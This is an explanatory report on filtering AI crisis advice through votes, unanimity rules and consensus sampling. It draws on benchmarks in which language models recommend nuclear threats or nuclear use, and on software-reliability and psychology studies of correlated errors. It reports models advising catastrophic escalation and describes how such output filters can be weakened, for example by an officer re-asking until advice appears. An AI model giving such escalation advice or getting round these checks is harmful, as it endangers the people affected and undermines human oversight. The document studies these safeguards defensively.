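Unanimity worked very well in mathematics, but on MMLU-Pro three in ten unanimous answers were wrong. The GPQA figure understates accuracy, because Liu found that two of the six unanimous errors were correct answers in a format that the marking software didn't recognise. Counting them as correct raises the accuracy to about 85%. In each of the other four, all the models had made the same assumption, and no agreement rule can catch an error that every model makes. On one question, all four models gave a heat of formation per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

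Discussion before the vote makes unanimity less trustworthy. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three models debate MMLU-Pro questions. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 test questions, and after debating, they unanimously chose a wrong answer on 23.9% of those questions.

The researchers instead had each model state a probability for every option and averaged the results. They used questions with known answers to set a cutoff that the right option would pass 95% of the time. If only one option passes, the system releases it. If several pass, it sends them to a person. After the last round, this rule held back 81.9% of the 586 unanimous wrong answers, but also 31.9% of the 3,434 unanimous right ones. About 4% of the unanimous answers it didn't hold back were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

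A simpler rule that required an average probability of at least 95% did nearly as well, catching 79.4% of the wrong answers and withholding 26.8% of the right ones. The more elaborate rule adds a list of remaining options and a 95% guarantee, but the guarantee holds only on average across questions. In mathematics, where the panel was already right about 95% of the time, the rule could nearly meet its target by releasing every answer, and it flagged only 11.4% of the unanimous errors. The guarantee also requires an answer key and new questions that resemble the old ones, and a crisis adviser has neither.

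Strict rules also withhold many answers. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* compared full agreement with majority voting on six datasets and found that full agreement did better on every key measure but left more cases for humans to decide. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models played strategic games and answered each scenario five times. All five answers matched in 92.7% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.4% for GPT-5 and 48.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. A unanimity rule would have withheld Llama's answers about seven times as often as Claude's, regardless of how good their choices were. Across the five runs of each escalation prompt in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the same rule would withhold advice on 57% of prompts, and a four-of-five rule on 33%.

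### A stricter threshold for catastrophic options

A high threshold for all advice blocks harmless recommendations along with dangerous ones. Suppose three of five members recommend using a hotline, one a conventional strike and one nuclear use. A rule that requires four votes for everything withholds the hotline recommendation. If four members recommend nuclear use and one recommends the hotline, the same rule releases the nuclear recommendation. A system that requires three votes for ordinary advice and five for nuclear use would release the hotline recommendation in the first case and withhold the nuclear one in the second, which is the right result if a single objection should stop a nuclear recommendation.

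The builder must also decide what happens to the blocked votes. If the software deletes the four nuclear votes and counts the rest, it will report unanimous support for the hotline based on one vote. It should instead report that no option met its threshold.

A two-level rule also requires a list of catastrophic options, and any list will leave something out. For example, a conventional attack on a nuclear power's early-warning radars could provoke a nuclear reply, but it would probably be classed as conventional and left off the list. Holding fire can also be catastrophic if a suspected attack is real. Setting a stricter threshold only for action assumes that acting wrongly is worse than waiting wrongly. That assumption is easy to defend for nuclear use, which is irreversible, but officials responsible for policy should decide whether to adopt it, not the software's builders.

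### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a filter that needs no list of dangerous answers. It uses the probability that each model gives to an answer, instead of counting votes. The builder has $k$ models and chooses two numbers: $s$, how many of the models to count on being safe, and $R$, the maximum number of attempts. The procedure then runs as follows:

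1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and draw an answer $y$ from it. This is the same as drawing from the mixture, the average of the models' answer distributions.
2. Find the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$, and sort these from lowest to highest as $p_{(1)}(y), \dots, p_{(k)}(y)$.
3. Divide the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities by the average of all $k$, and release $y$ with a probability equal to that ratio:

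$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_{(i)}(y)}$$

4. If $y$ isn't released, discard it and start again. After $R$ failed rounds, abstain.

When all the models assign an answer the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the filter always releases the answer, but when only one model assigns it a high probability, the ratio is small.

Risk here means the probability of returning an answer from a given unsafe set. The filter's risk is guaranteed to be at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. This guarantee holds for any choice of unsafe set and doesn't require identifying the safest models.

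The proof starts with the chance of drawing $y$ in any round, which is the average of all $k$ probabilities. Multiplying by the ratio in step 3 cancels that average, so the chance that a round returns $y$ is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities. For each answer, the $s$ lowest probabilities can't add up to more than the probabilities given by the $s$ safest models. Adding over all unsafe answers shows that one round's risk is at most the average risk of those models, so the total risk over $R$ rounds is at most $R$ times that average.

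### A worked case

Suppose that two cautious models and one that favours nuclear use answer the same crisis prompt, with $k = 3$, $s = 2$ and $R = 3$:

| | No escalation | Conventional force | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Model B | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Model C | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Average of all three | 50% | 32.7% | 17.3% |
| Average of the two lowest | 40% | 29.5% | 1% |
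| Chance of release once drawn | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Final output | 55.3% | 40.8% | 1.4% |

A member picked at random recommends nuclear use 17% of the time. The filter does so 1.4% of the time, within its guaranteed limit of 3%, and abstains 2.6% of the time. With a single round, it would recommend nuclear use 1.0% of the time but abstain 29.5% of the time.

More rounds add little risk here. With ten rounds, the guarantee allows a risk of 10%, but the actual rate is still only 1.4%. Let $Z$ be the chance that a single round returns any answer, which is 70.5% here. The filter's risk can't exceed the average risk of the $s$ safest models divided by $Z$, however many rounds it runs.

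A simpler rule does about as well on this panel. Each model answers once, and the system releases any answer that two of them give. If no two agree, it tries again, up to three attempts in total. This rule recommends nuclear use 1.3% of the time and abstains 1.2% of the time. Consensus sampling does better when one member is extreme. If model C always recommended nuclear use, the simple rule's nuclear rate would rise to 3.3% and the sampler's to 1.8%, though the sampler would abstain 16% of the time, compared with 9% for the simple rule. A builder could justify the simple rule for a short menu with reasonable members.

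Consensus sampling also doesn't make advice more consistent, because its output is still a random draw. In the worked example, asking the same question twice would give the same result less than half the time.

Suppose all three models have the same distribution, with a 30% chance of recommending nuclear use. Every ratio equals 1, so the filter never abstains and recommends nuclear use 30% of the time. If the models agree on the 30% but split the other 70% differently, the nuclear rate can rise. For example, if they give no escalation 40%, 50% and 30%, and conventional force 30%, 20% and 40%, the filter rejects some non-nuclear answers but no nuclear ones, and the nuclear rate rises to 33%. The guarantee still holds, but it offers no protection here because it only limits the nuclear rate to three times 30%, or 90%.

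### What consensus sampling needs

The filter needs output probabilities, which are hard to get for crisis advice. When a model reasons before it answers, the builder can only estimate them from repeated samples, so the filter's guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are. An option with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples.

Commercial services may also hide low probabilities. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) tested a related method that combines models one token at a time. With the model K2.6, the system abstained where the two distributions it was comparing had no next token in common. Requesting a longer list of tokens didn't help, because the sampling settings had already removed the unlikely ones.

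The safe models must also overlap, which means they give substantial probability to the same answers. The overlap between two models is the sum, across all answers, of the lower of their two probabilities. Models A and B overlap by 90%. Kalai and colleagues show that if the two safe models in a panel of three overlap by only 20%, the chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. It takes 22 rounds to bring that limit below 10%, and the guarantee then allows a risk of up to 22 times the safe models' average.

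In free text, even harmless models can have almost no overlap, because small differences in wording accumulate over a long answer. Having the models choose from a menu of answers helps a great deal. Kalai and colleagues also suggest having large models write short hints for a small, trusted model that produces the answer, but they leave that for future work.

Finally, there must be at least $s$ safe members. If model B in the worked case behaved like model C, the filter would recommend nuclear use 33% of the time, almost as often as a random member of that panel. Setting $s = 1$ would cut this to under 2%, and the filter would abstain 12.5% of the time. But at $s = 1$, a single member can make the filter always abstain by giving zero probability to everything the others propose.

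### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) introduced Reliable Consensus Sampling, in which the system goes back to the answers it rejected after $R$ failed rounds instead of abstaining. It keeps up to $s$ of those answers, choosing the ones with the highest release ratios. For each one, it adds up the $k - s$ highest probabilities that the models gave it, and it returns the answer with the largest total.

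In the worked case, this raises the nuclear rate from 1.4% to 2.1%. The system forces an answer only 2.6% of the time, but when it does, the answer is nuclear use 27% of the time, which is worse than picking a member at random. This happens because $k - s$ is 1 here, so the last step follows whichever single model gives the highest probability to one of the remaining answers.

The paper adds a term to its proof for these forced answers and argues that the term becomes negligible as $R$ grows. That is true when the models overlap well, but then ordinary consensus sampling hardly ever abstains either. When they overlap poorly, the system forces more answers, and those answers have the least support.

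In simulations where most models were safe, the new method had a reported "safe rate" of 82.9%, compared with 20.4% for ordinary consensus sampling. The safe rate is the share of all runs that returned an answer from a safe model, so every abstention lowers it, and the ordinary method abstained in 71.8% of runs. By subtraction, the ordinary method returned an answer from an unsafe model in about 8% of runs and the new method in about 17%. For crisis advice, the rate of unsafe answers seems more relevant than the safe rate.

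The paper also proposes a variant where models score each candidate answer when their probabilities aren't available, but it doesn't report any tests of this variant.

### Abstention and what follows it

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* defends the change by arguing that users need answers to ordinary requests in fields such as mathematics, medicine and programming. A government in a crisis has other advisers, so it can more easily do without a software recommendation than undo a bad one. The argument still partly applies, because the crisis continues while the system withholds advice.

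The effect of withholding advice depends on the orders already in place. It favours restraint if forces are holding their positions, but retaliation if a commander has orders to retaliate at a set hour unless told otherwise. In the second case, a filter that withholds a recommendation to wait makes the outcome worse. Builders therefore need to find out what would happen without advice before they treat abstention as safe.

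Delay can also do harm. In principle, a system should release advice when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm it would then do, is less than the harm from waiting. Nobody can measure that chance for crisis advice, but the comparison still helps in setting thresholds. As a deadline approaches, it makes sense to require fewer votes for steps that can be reversed, such as raising an alert or calling the other side. Lowering the threshold for a nuclear strike because time is short would weaken the protection when a hurried mistake is most likely.

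When models disagree, a system can consult more of them. Liu tested a system that accepts an answer when two models agree and otherwise consults all four. It matched the full panel's accuracy on every test, and consulted the other two models on 3% of school mathematics problems and 70% of GPQA questions. But it always returned an answer, and on GPQA that answer was right only 36.9% of the time. Extra models can resolve a chance disagreement, but a crisis system needs a further step for when the models still disagree.

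A person should normally handle that step, and they need more than a notice that the system has abstained. Wang and colleagues pass on the options that remain plausible, which gives the reviewer somewhere to start. For crisis advice, the system could add the vote counts, the main reasons for each option and any factual claims the members disagree on. If the split comes from a disputed radar track, checking the track will help more than another vote.

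In case nobody can respond in time, officials can choose a holding plan in advance, such as keeping forces where they are, verifying the warning and opening a channel to the other side. The system should label this plan as a standing default so that nobody mistakes it for the panel's advice. The plan has to suit the type of crisis, because staying in place is a poor default for forces under attack.

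The fallback must also limit repeated requests. An officer who gets no recommendation will be tempted to ask again until one appears, and each new request gives a bad answer another chance to get through. With consensus sampling, three requests of three rounds each give $R = 9$, so the guarantee in the worked case weakens from 3% to 9%. The software should count repeated requests about the same crisis towards a single limit, even if the officer rewords them.

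## Whether voting removes rare catastrophic advice or hides it

How much voting reduces a crisis adviser's rate of catastrophic recommendations depends on how those recommendations are spread across scenarios. An estimate that takes only the model's average rate over many scenarios, and calculates how often an answer that rare would win a vote, can be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### Three models with the same average

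Suppose that three models each recommend nuclear use in 3% of single answers, averaged over all scenarios. One does so 3% of the time in every scenario. Another does so 60% of the time in one scenario out of twenty and never in the rest. The last always does so in 3% of scenarios and never elsewhere. Applying the earlier majority formula to each scenario separately and averaging the results gives very different rates:

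| How the 3% is spread | Single answer | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 | Chance that repeating a prompt gives nuclear use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% in every scenario | 3% | 0.026% | practically 0 | 3% |
| 60% in 5% of scenarios | 3% | 3.4% | 4.2% | 60% |
| 100% in 3% of scenarios | 3% | 3% | 3% | 100% |

If the nuclear answers are spread evenly across scenarios, at least three of the five samples recommend nuclear use in about one in 3,900 votes. If they are concentrated in 5% of scenarios, where the model gives them 60% of the time, nuclear use wins 68% of the five-sample votes in those scenarios, or 3.4% of all votes. Taking more samples moves this rate towards 5%, because nuclear use is the most common answer in 5% of scenarios. If the model always gives the same answer to a scenario, voting cannot change it.

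Voting therefore removes scattered errors but entrenches concentrated ones. In a two-way vote, an error wins when it appears in more than half of the samples. With more options, it can win with a smaller share.

The last column provides an easy check. A builder who finds a catastrophic answer can send the same prompt again several times. If the same answer keeps appearing, voting will not remove it.

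### How the benchmark's nuclear answers cluster

The eight models tested by Jensen and colleagues fit none of these patterns exactly. DeepSeek chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 20% of its escalation answers, and 78% of those came from prompts on which its five runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options. The researchers conclude that much of DeepSeek's high rate reflects instability. A vote could remove some of the answers from these mixed prompts, but not the other 22%, which came from prompts on which all five runs chose nuclear options.

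The share that a vote would remove may be lower than 78%, because nuclear options may have won on some of the mixed prompts. Jensen and colleagues released their parsed answers, from which anyone could compute the rates before and after a vote, but they have not published that calculation. Their published figures do set rough limits.

On a mixed prompt, between one and four of the five answers are nuclear. A vote between "nuclear" and "non-nuclear" helps most if every mixed prompt has two nuclear answers, because all of them lose. It does most harm if as many mixed prompts as possible have three, because each of those votes then turns two non-nuclear answers into nuclear ones. The limits look like this:

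| Model | Nuclear use, single answers | Nuclear threat or use, single answers | Prompts with mixed runs | Nuclear threat or use after a vote of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0% | 10% | 17% | 3% to 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.8% | 20% | 42% | 4% to 23% |
| ERNIE | 0.7% | 8% | 17% | 2% to 12% |
| Gemini | 1.9% | 13% | 13% | 8% to 18% |
| GLM | 1.0% | 23% | 34% | 9% to 36% |
| GPT | under 0.01% | 15% | 21% | 7% to 24% |
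| Llama | 0.7% | 10% | 20% | 2% to 14% |
| Qwen | 0.9% | 16% | 27% | 5% to 25% |

The limits are approximate because the benchmark's rates weight every scenario equally, while its figures for mixed runs weight every prompt equally. Still, they show that the published averages are not enough to determine whether voting would lower or raise a model's nuclear rate. DeepSeek's rate would probably fall, because its mixed prompts averaged about 1.9 nuclear answers out of five, and the rate would rise only if almost all of those prompts had exactly one or exactly three nuclear answers.

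Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and at least three-fifths of its nuclear advice would survive a vote. It also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, or roughly 570 answers across 5,916 prompts. The way those answers were spread across runs matters even more here, and Jensen and colleagues don't report it. If every prompt had the same small chance of producing a nuclear-use answer, five-sample votes would be expected to recommend nuclear use on less than one prompt in the whole benchmark. If the 570 answers were grouped so that all five answers to a prompt recommended nuclear use, the votes would recommend it on about 114 prompts, and if they were grouped three to a prompt, on about 190.

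### Threats and use

Nearly all the benchmark's nuclear answers are threats. A threat can start a disaster, but it leaves time to back down, whereas a launch doesn't. If a builder reports a single rate for threats and nuclear use combined, halving the threats would make the system look much safer even if nuclear use didn't fall.

Combining votes for a nuclear threat with votes for nuclear use can also change which option wins, as any vote by tier can. Suppose two votes are for a nuclear threat, two are for no escalation and one is for nuclear use. If each option is counted separately, the threat and no escalation tie, but if the nuclear options are combined, they win 3 to 2.

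Press reports also blur the distinction. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* applies Payne's 95% figure for tactical nuclear use to two very different things, launching nuclear strikes and "nuclear signalling".

### Two ways of hiding

Voting can hide catastrophic advice in two senses, and a system may do one without the other.

Voting can hide from the recipient that a model sometimes advises catastrophe. If a model recommends nuclear use 3% of the time in every scenario, an officer who asks it 50 questions and gets a single sample for each has a 78% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. If each answer is instead the majority of five samples, the chance is about 1.3%. The officer gets better advice but loses the evidence that would have taught them to distrust the model.

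Voting can also hide catastrophic advice if the system still gives it under conditions that nobody has examined. GLM chose nuclear options in 12.6% of answers when it advised the United States and 55% when it advised North Korea. If we assume for simplicity that every prompt about a country had that country's average rate, a five-sample vote would return nuclear advice 1.6% of the time for the United States and 59% of the time for North Korea. The North Korean rate would go from about four times the American rate to 36 times. Testers who used only American prompts would report that voting had nearly solved the problem, even though it had made the advice to North Korea slightly worse.

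Voting can also remove catastrophic advice while hiding the risk that it will return. If a model recommends a nuclear strike in 40% of samples, anyone using single answers will soon notice, but a vote over 101 samples returns the strike only 2% of the time. If the crisis then worsens and the share rises to 60%, the vote returns the strike 98% of the time. Users of single answers would have had plenty of warning, while users of the vote would see the advice suddenly change from almost never recommending a strike to almost always recommending one. Prompt changes do affect these rates. Adding two sentences to the benchmark's prompts, one on a threat to national survival and one raising a strategic nuclear strike, increased DeepSeek's nuclear-option rate by 8 percentage points.

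A change of format can matter more than a change of wording. Every model in the benchmark chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers. In Payne's games, where models led opposing states over many turns, nuclear use was "near-universal", according to his remarks reported by Common Dreams. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Payne counted games rather than answers and tested some different versions of the models. If each decision carried a 10% chance of nuclear use, a game with 20 decisions would have an 88% chance of including it. Still, a ministry that approved a voting system based only on single questions would know little about how it behaves in a long crisis.

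### The case for leaving the outlier out

A good system arguably should hide rare answers from the recipient, because advice does harm only if someone acts on it. Human staffs routinely discard bad drafts, and few people would expect a president to read every option a planner crossed out. If a model recommends nuclear use in one sample out of a hundred because of an unlucky word early in its reasoning, that recommendation may have little to do with the crisis.

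Showing readers the rare catastrophic advice could also do harm. A conventional strike looks moderate next to a nuclear launch, so a reader may settle on it as the sensible middle course even though most samples advised holding fire. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), an article on the psychology of nuclear decisions, warns of the dangers of "deceptive comparisons" and calls for decision-support systems that allow for the limits of human cognition. Jensen and colleagues also worry that tools offering nuclear threats readily could help make such threats seem normal.

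The argument for discarding an outlier is that the decision-maker might act on it if it were shown. This seems right for scattered errors, provided someone has established that they are scattered. It is much weaker for a model whose nuclear answers cluster, because an answer that loses the vote on one prompt is then a sign of what will win on a similar one. The argument also doesn't apply to the people who approve and maintain the system, who aren't tempted to act on the outlier and need the full vote counts to find out where it comes from.

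### Programs that fail together

Engineers have dealt with the concentrated kind of error for decades. A faulty program usually gives the same wrong output whenever it receives the same input, so a vote among five copies doesn't correct the error. In N-version programming, separate teams write different programs to one specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes, and the system follows the majority. The vote can still give the wrong result if several programs fail for the same reason, which is called common-cause failure.

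*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test. The task resembled crisis advice in that each program had to judge from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a version and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

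Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127. Eight versions failed at once on two of the tests.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Neither mistake came from the specification, and programmers at both universities shared the first faults that Knight and Leveson examined. The programmer with the most experience of such systems shared several faults with others.

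In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report that apparently unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of two programs, caused both to fail on the same input. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) followed up with a study of the faults in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Similarly, two language models on a panel might reach the same disastrous recommendation by different reasoning, and a reader who compared their reasons would wrongly take the agreement as independent support.

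### What the critics said, and how much voting helped

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process instead of proper N-version programming. In their own study with six versions, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because programs defeat a vote by failing on the same input, and the six-version study did not report how often they did. Researchers in a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities did test for such shared failures, and they also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

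Another objection was about what counts as failure. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only when its members make similar errors at the same time, because if they fail in different ways there is no majority and so no wrong output. Knight and Leveson replied that a program has failed if it produces nothing when it should produce something, and that by Joseph's standard a program that stopped every time would be perfectly reliable.

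They are plainly right about an interceptor, but whether they are right about an adviser depends on what happens without advice, as with any abstention. Their paper describes a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed, which works because trains can usually wait. Joseph's definition fits better when a government can wait too.

Voting can still help. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, and a voting group of three failed on about 4 in 100,000, roughly an 18-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one input in a million, so a builder who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

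Engineers still disagree about whether this is worthwhile. Hatton (1997) reanalysed the same data in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version*, and the published article, *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, concludes that running diverse programs in parallel is clearly superior, especially where failure has serious consequences. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) argues that the gain is real but too small to justify the expense, and cites work by Lui Sha which found that money is almost always better spent on one reliable program. Knight and Leveson only asked for caution, noting that their result came from one small application. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical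 systems require.

*Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions of a program cheap. This weakens the cost argument against using them, but the versions can still fail on the same inputs. Suppose three models each recommend nuclear use in 3% of scenarios, and do so every time they are given those scenarios. If each model's 3% is independent of the others', a majority vote cuts the rate to 0.26%. If all three models share a third of these scenarios, the rate can't fall below 1%, and if they share all of them, it stays at 3%.

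The benchmark gives some reason to expect overlap. The eight models came from eight developers in two countries, yet seven of them chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Some of this may be sound strategic reasoning, since states differ in their nuclear doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues decline to call it bias. Even so, the country named in the prompt pushed nearly every model in the same direction, which is consistent with a common cause.

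### More guards and less security

Redundancy can also change the behaviour of the people around a system. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, examined the rush to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and warned that it could backfire in three ways. Each extra guard might be working for the attackers, and one traitor can defeat the whole force, which is a form of common-mode error. Guards may also shirk, each relying on the others. And an organisation that feels safer may overcompensate by taking more risks.

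Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that these effects exist but objected that nobody knew how strong they were. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn kept the starting point and changed the penalty. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, and the guards succeed or fail independently, its overall effectiveness is:

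| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 | Each extra guard multiplies effectiveness by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Depending on the assumption, the six guards are either useless or almost perfect. Bunn thought the subtractive version implausible, because many sites around the world employ large guard forces. He also described ways a larger force can improve security. Guards who expect to be outgunned may run, while a larger force may stand and fight, and a single traitor matters much less among twenty defenders than among five. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated Sagan's three hypotheses and found support for two of them, including common-mode error. But a simulation also depends on its assumptions, so it can't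 replace the data Bunn wanted from exercises with mock attackers.

Only part of this carries over to voting. Shirking doesn't arise among samples drawn separately from one model, because each is generated without information about the others. A larger panel is more likely to include a compromised model, but a majority rule limits what one bad member can do. Bunn made a similar argument about larger guard forces.

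Shirking and overcompensation are more worrying among the people who use the system. A reviewer who hears that 24 of 25 samples agreed may check the recommendation less carefully, although the agreement shows only what the model tends to answer. Officials may also start using the system for decisions they would never have entrusted to a single answer. If voting makes catastrophic advice ten times rarer per question, and officials then ask twenty times as many questions on which such advice is possible, they should expect twice as much of it. Bunn's objection applies here too, since no one can determine the size of this effect by argument alone. A ministry could measure it by recording what officials ask the system, and how often they check its advice, before and after it introduces voting.

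## Showing disagreement to the person who decides

Suppose that a neighbouring state has massed landing craft opposite an allied island, and a model answers a prompt about the crisis 25 times. A commander could receive a short report containing only the winning recommendation, "threaten conventional force". A full report of the same answers might look like this:

| Recommendation | Answers | Main reason | Assumption behind it |
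|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten conventional force | 11 | A warning now may prevent a landing | The landing craft are a test of resolve |
| No escalation | 9 | A threat could provoke the attack it is meant to prevent | The craft are there for an exercise |
| Threaten nuclear force | 5 | Nothing else can deter a landing in time | Reinforcements are two weeks away |

With the short report, the commander can do little except accept or reject the advice. With the full report, the commander can ask intelligence staff whether the neighbour announced an exercise, because the two largest groups differ on that question. A commander who knows that reinforcements are only four days away can also see that the case for a nuclear threat is based on a mistake. Staff can then add the correct figure to the prompt and sample again, which is better than guessing how those five votes would change.

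The counts also show how weak the result is. Fourteen of the 25 answers recommended something other than the winner. If the model's true probabilities match these shares, no escalation would get more votes than the conventional threat in nearly three out of ten new sets of 25 answers.

The reasons need checking too, since models can make the same recommendation for different reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models on clinical decisions. On average, two models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but only about 9% of the concepts either cited appeared in both explanations. Different reasons can both be sound, but 11 votes for a threat may rest on several arguments, some of them incompatible. When the models' answers were more consistent, their explanations also scored lower for faithfulness, which is how well the stated reasons match what produced the answer. A commander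 should therefore check a model's stated reason rather than assume it shows how the model reached its answer.

### Many voices from one source

Readers of a vote count may mistake 25 answers from one model for 25 separate opinions. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested for a similar mistake with 240 people in each experiment. In one experiment, participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that it would keep improving. Some read one optimistic and one pessimistic article. Others read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one, and the optimistic articles either each cited a different expert or all cited the same one.

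Compared with the balanced pair, four articles raised agreement by 15 points when they cited four experts and by 13 when they cited one. The difference was not statistically significant. Participants were good at identifying which experts they had read about, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. The effect was about the same when the articles were student essays on a Swedish tax, which suggests that it didn't depend on participants assuming that journalists check their experts.

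In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container and paid them for accuracy. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. In one round these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. Some participants saw the four estimates directly. Others saw the first computer's 12 and its average with each of the other estimates, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. They could work out the original estimates from these numbers, but anyone who simply averaged the four would get 9.88, because the 12 was counted repeatedly.

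Most participants either corrected fully for the repetition or hardly corrected at all. The mistake almost disappeared when they had only two messages to combine. It also became rare when they saw the overlapping and the separate messages in the same session, which drew their attention to the difference.

False agreement can also make people more confident but less accurate. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) found this in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, where people revised their estimates after seeing other people's. Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence* describes the task: participants estimated the calories in foods such as a bowl of rice, saw three advisers' opinions and then bet on their revised answers.

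People don't always ignore overlap completely. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analysed answers from 315 online workers to 389 multiple-choice questions and rejected the hypothesis that the workers neglected correlation entirely. They also trusted GPT-4o, their AI adviser, too little. Their accuracy with its help was 85.1%, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. But each worker had only one AI adviser, so the result doesn't show how people would treat several related models.

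Naming the models in a report may not be enough. Yousif and colleagues asked another group to identify the experts before giving their ratings, and the repeated expert still raised agreement by 11 points. Enke and Zimmermann's results suggest that people can correct for overlap once they think about what it means. A report should therefore explain the overlap, for example, "All 25 answers come from one model and should count as one source." A panel's report needs a similar warning, because Spiro found that three leading models were worth only about 1.2 independent forecasters.

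### Unanimous and divided AI panels

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on panels. Its main study gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on 50 cases. Each person predicted one of three things: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Participants answered before and after seeing the advice.

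Three advisers improved accuracy over one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (about 68% against 64%), but not significantly on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. Among people with five advisers, the way the panel split made a large difference to how often those who had disagreed with the majority switched to its answer:

| Split among the five advisers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
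|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

People also gave up correct answers more often when the advisers were unanimous. On the income task, people whose first answer was right kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, and 60% of the time when only two were. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissenter reduces the pressure to conform. That is plausible, but the study did not assign the splits at random. Advisers may have agreed more often when the evidence was clearer, which would also make people more willing to switch.

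After 3–2 splits, accuracy didn't improve significantly on any task, and confidence fell on income and reoffending. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, but some of the caution was probably justified. If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a 3–2 majority is also right only 70% of the time.

The opposite mistake is to treat every split as a sign of failure. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers dissent 61% of the time. They suggest telling users how much disagreement to expect, which requires an estimate of the advisers' accuracy. Nobody has such an estimate for crisis recommendations, but a builder could compare the current split with those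 on earlier exercise prompts and tell the commander whether it is unusual.

### Reasons that persuade

Adding detail to a report can make people follow it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI that combined several kinds of data gave correct advice in 75% of cases. People who saw only its overall advice responded appropriately, by following correct advice or overriding wrong advice, 61.8% of the time. This rose to 66.9% when people also saw explanations and separate advice from each kind of data. The gain came from following the AI more often, not from telling correct advice from wrong advice. Following it every time would have worked better still, but that is a poor strategy when an adviser's accuracy is unknown.

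Showing contradictions seems more useful than showing explanations alone. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies within an explanation reduced their reliance on wrong ones. Putting conflicting reasons side by side, as in the full report above, might have a similar effect. Showing several answers without guidance may help less. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found that seeing several of a system's responses did not significantly change how trustworthy people rated it, although in interviews they described checking the responses against one another. Some took disagreement as a sign that the model knew more, and it would be worrying if a decision-maker interpreted five votes for a nuclear threat that way.

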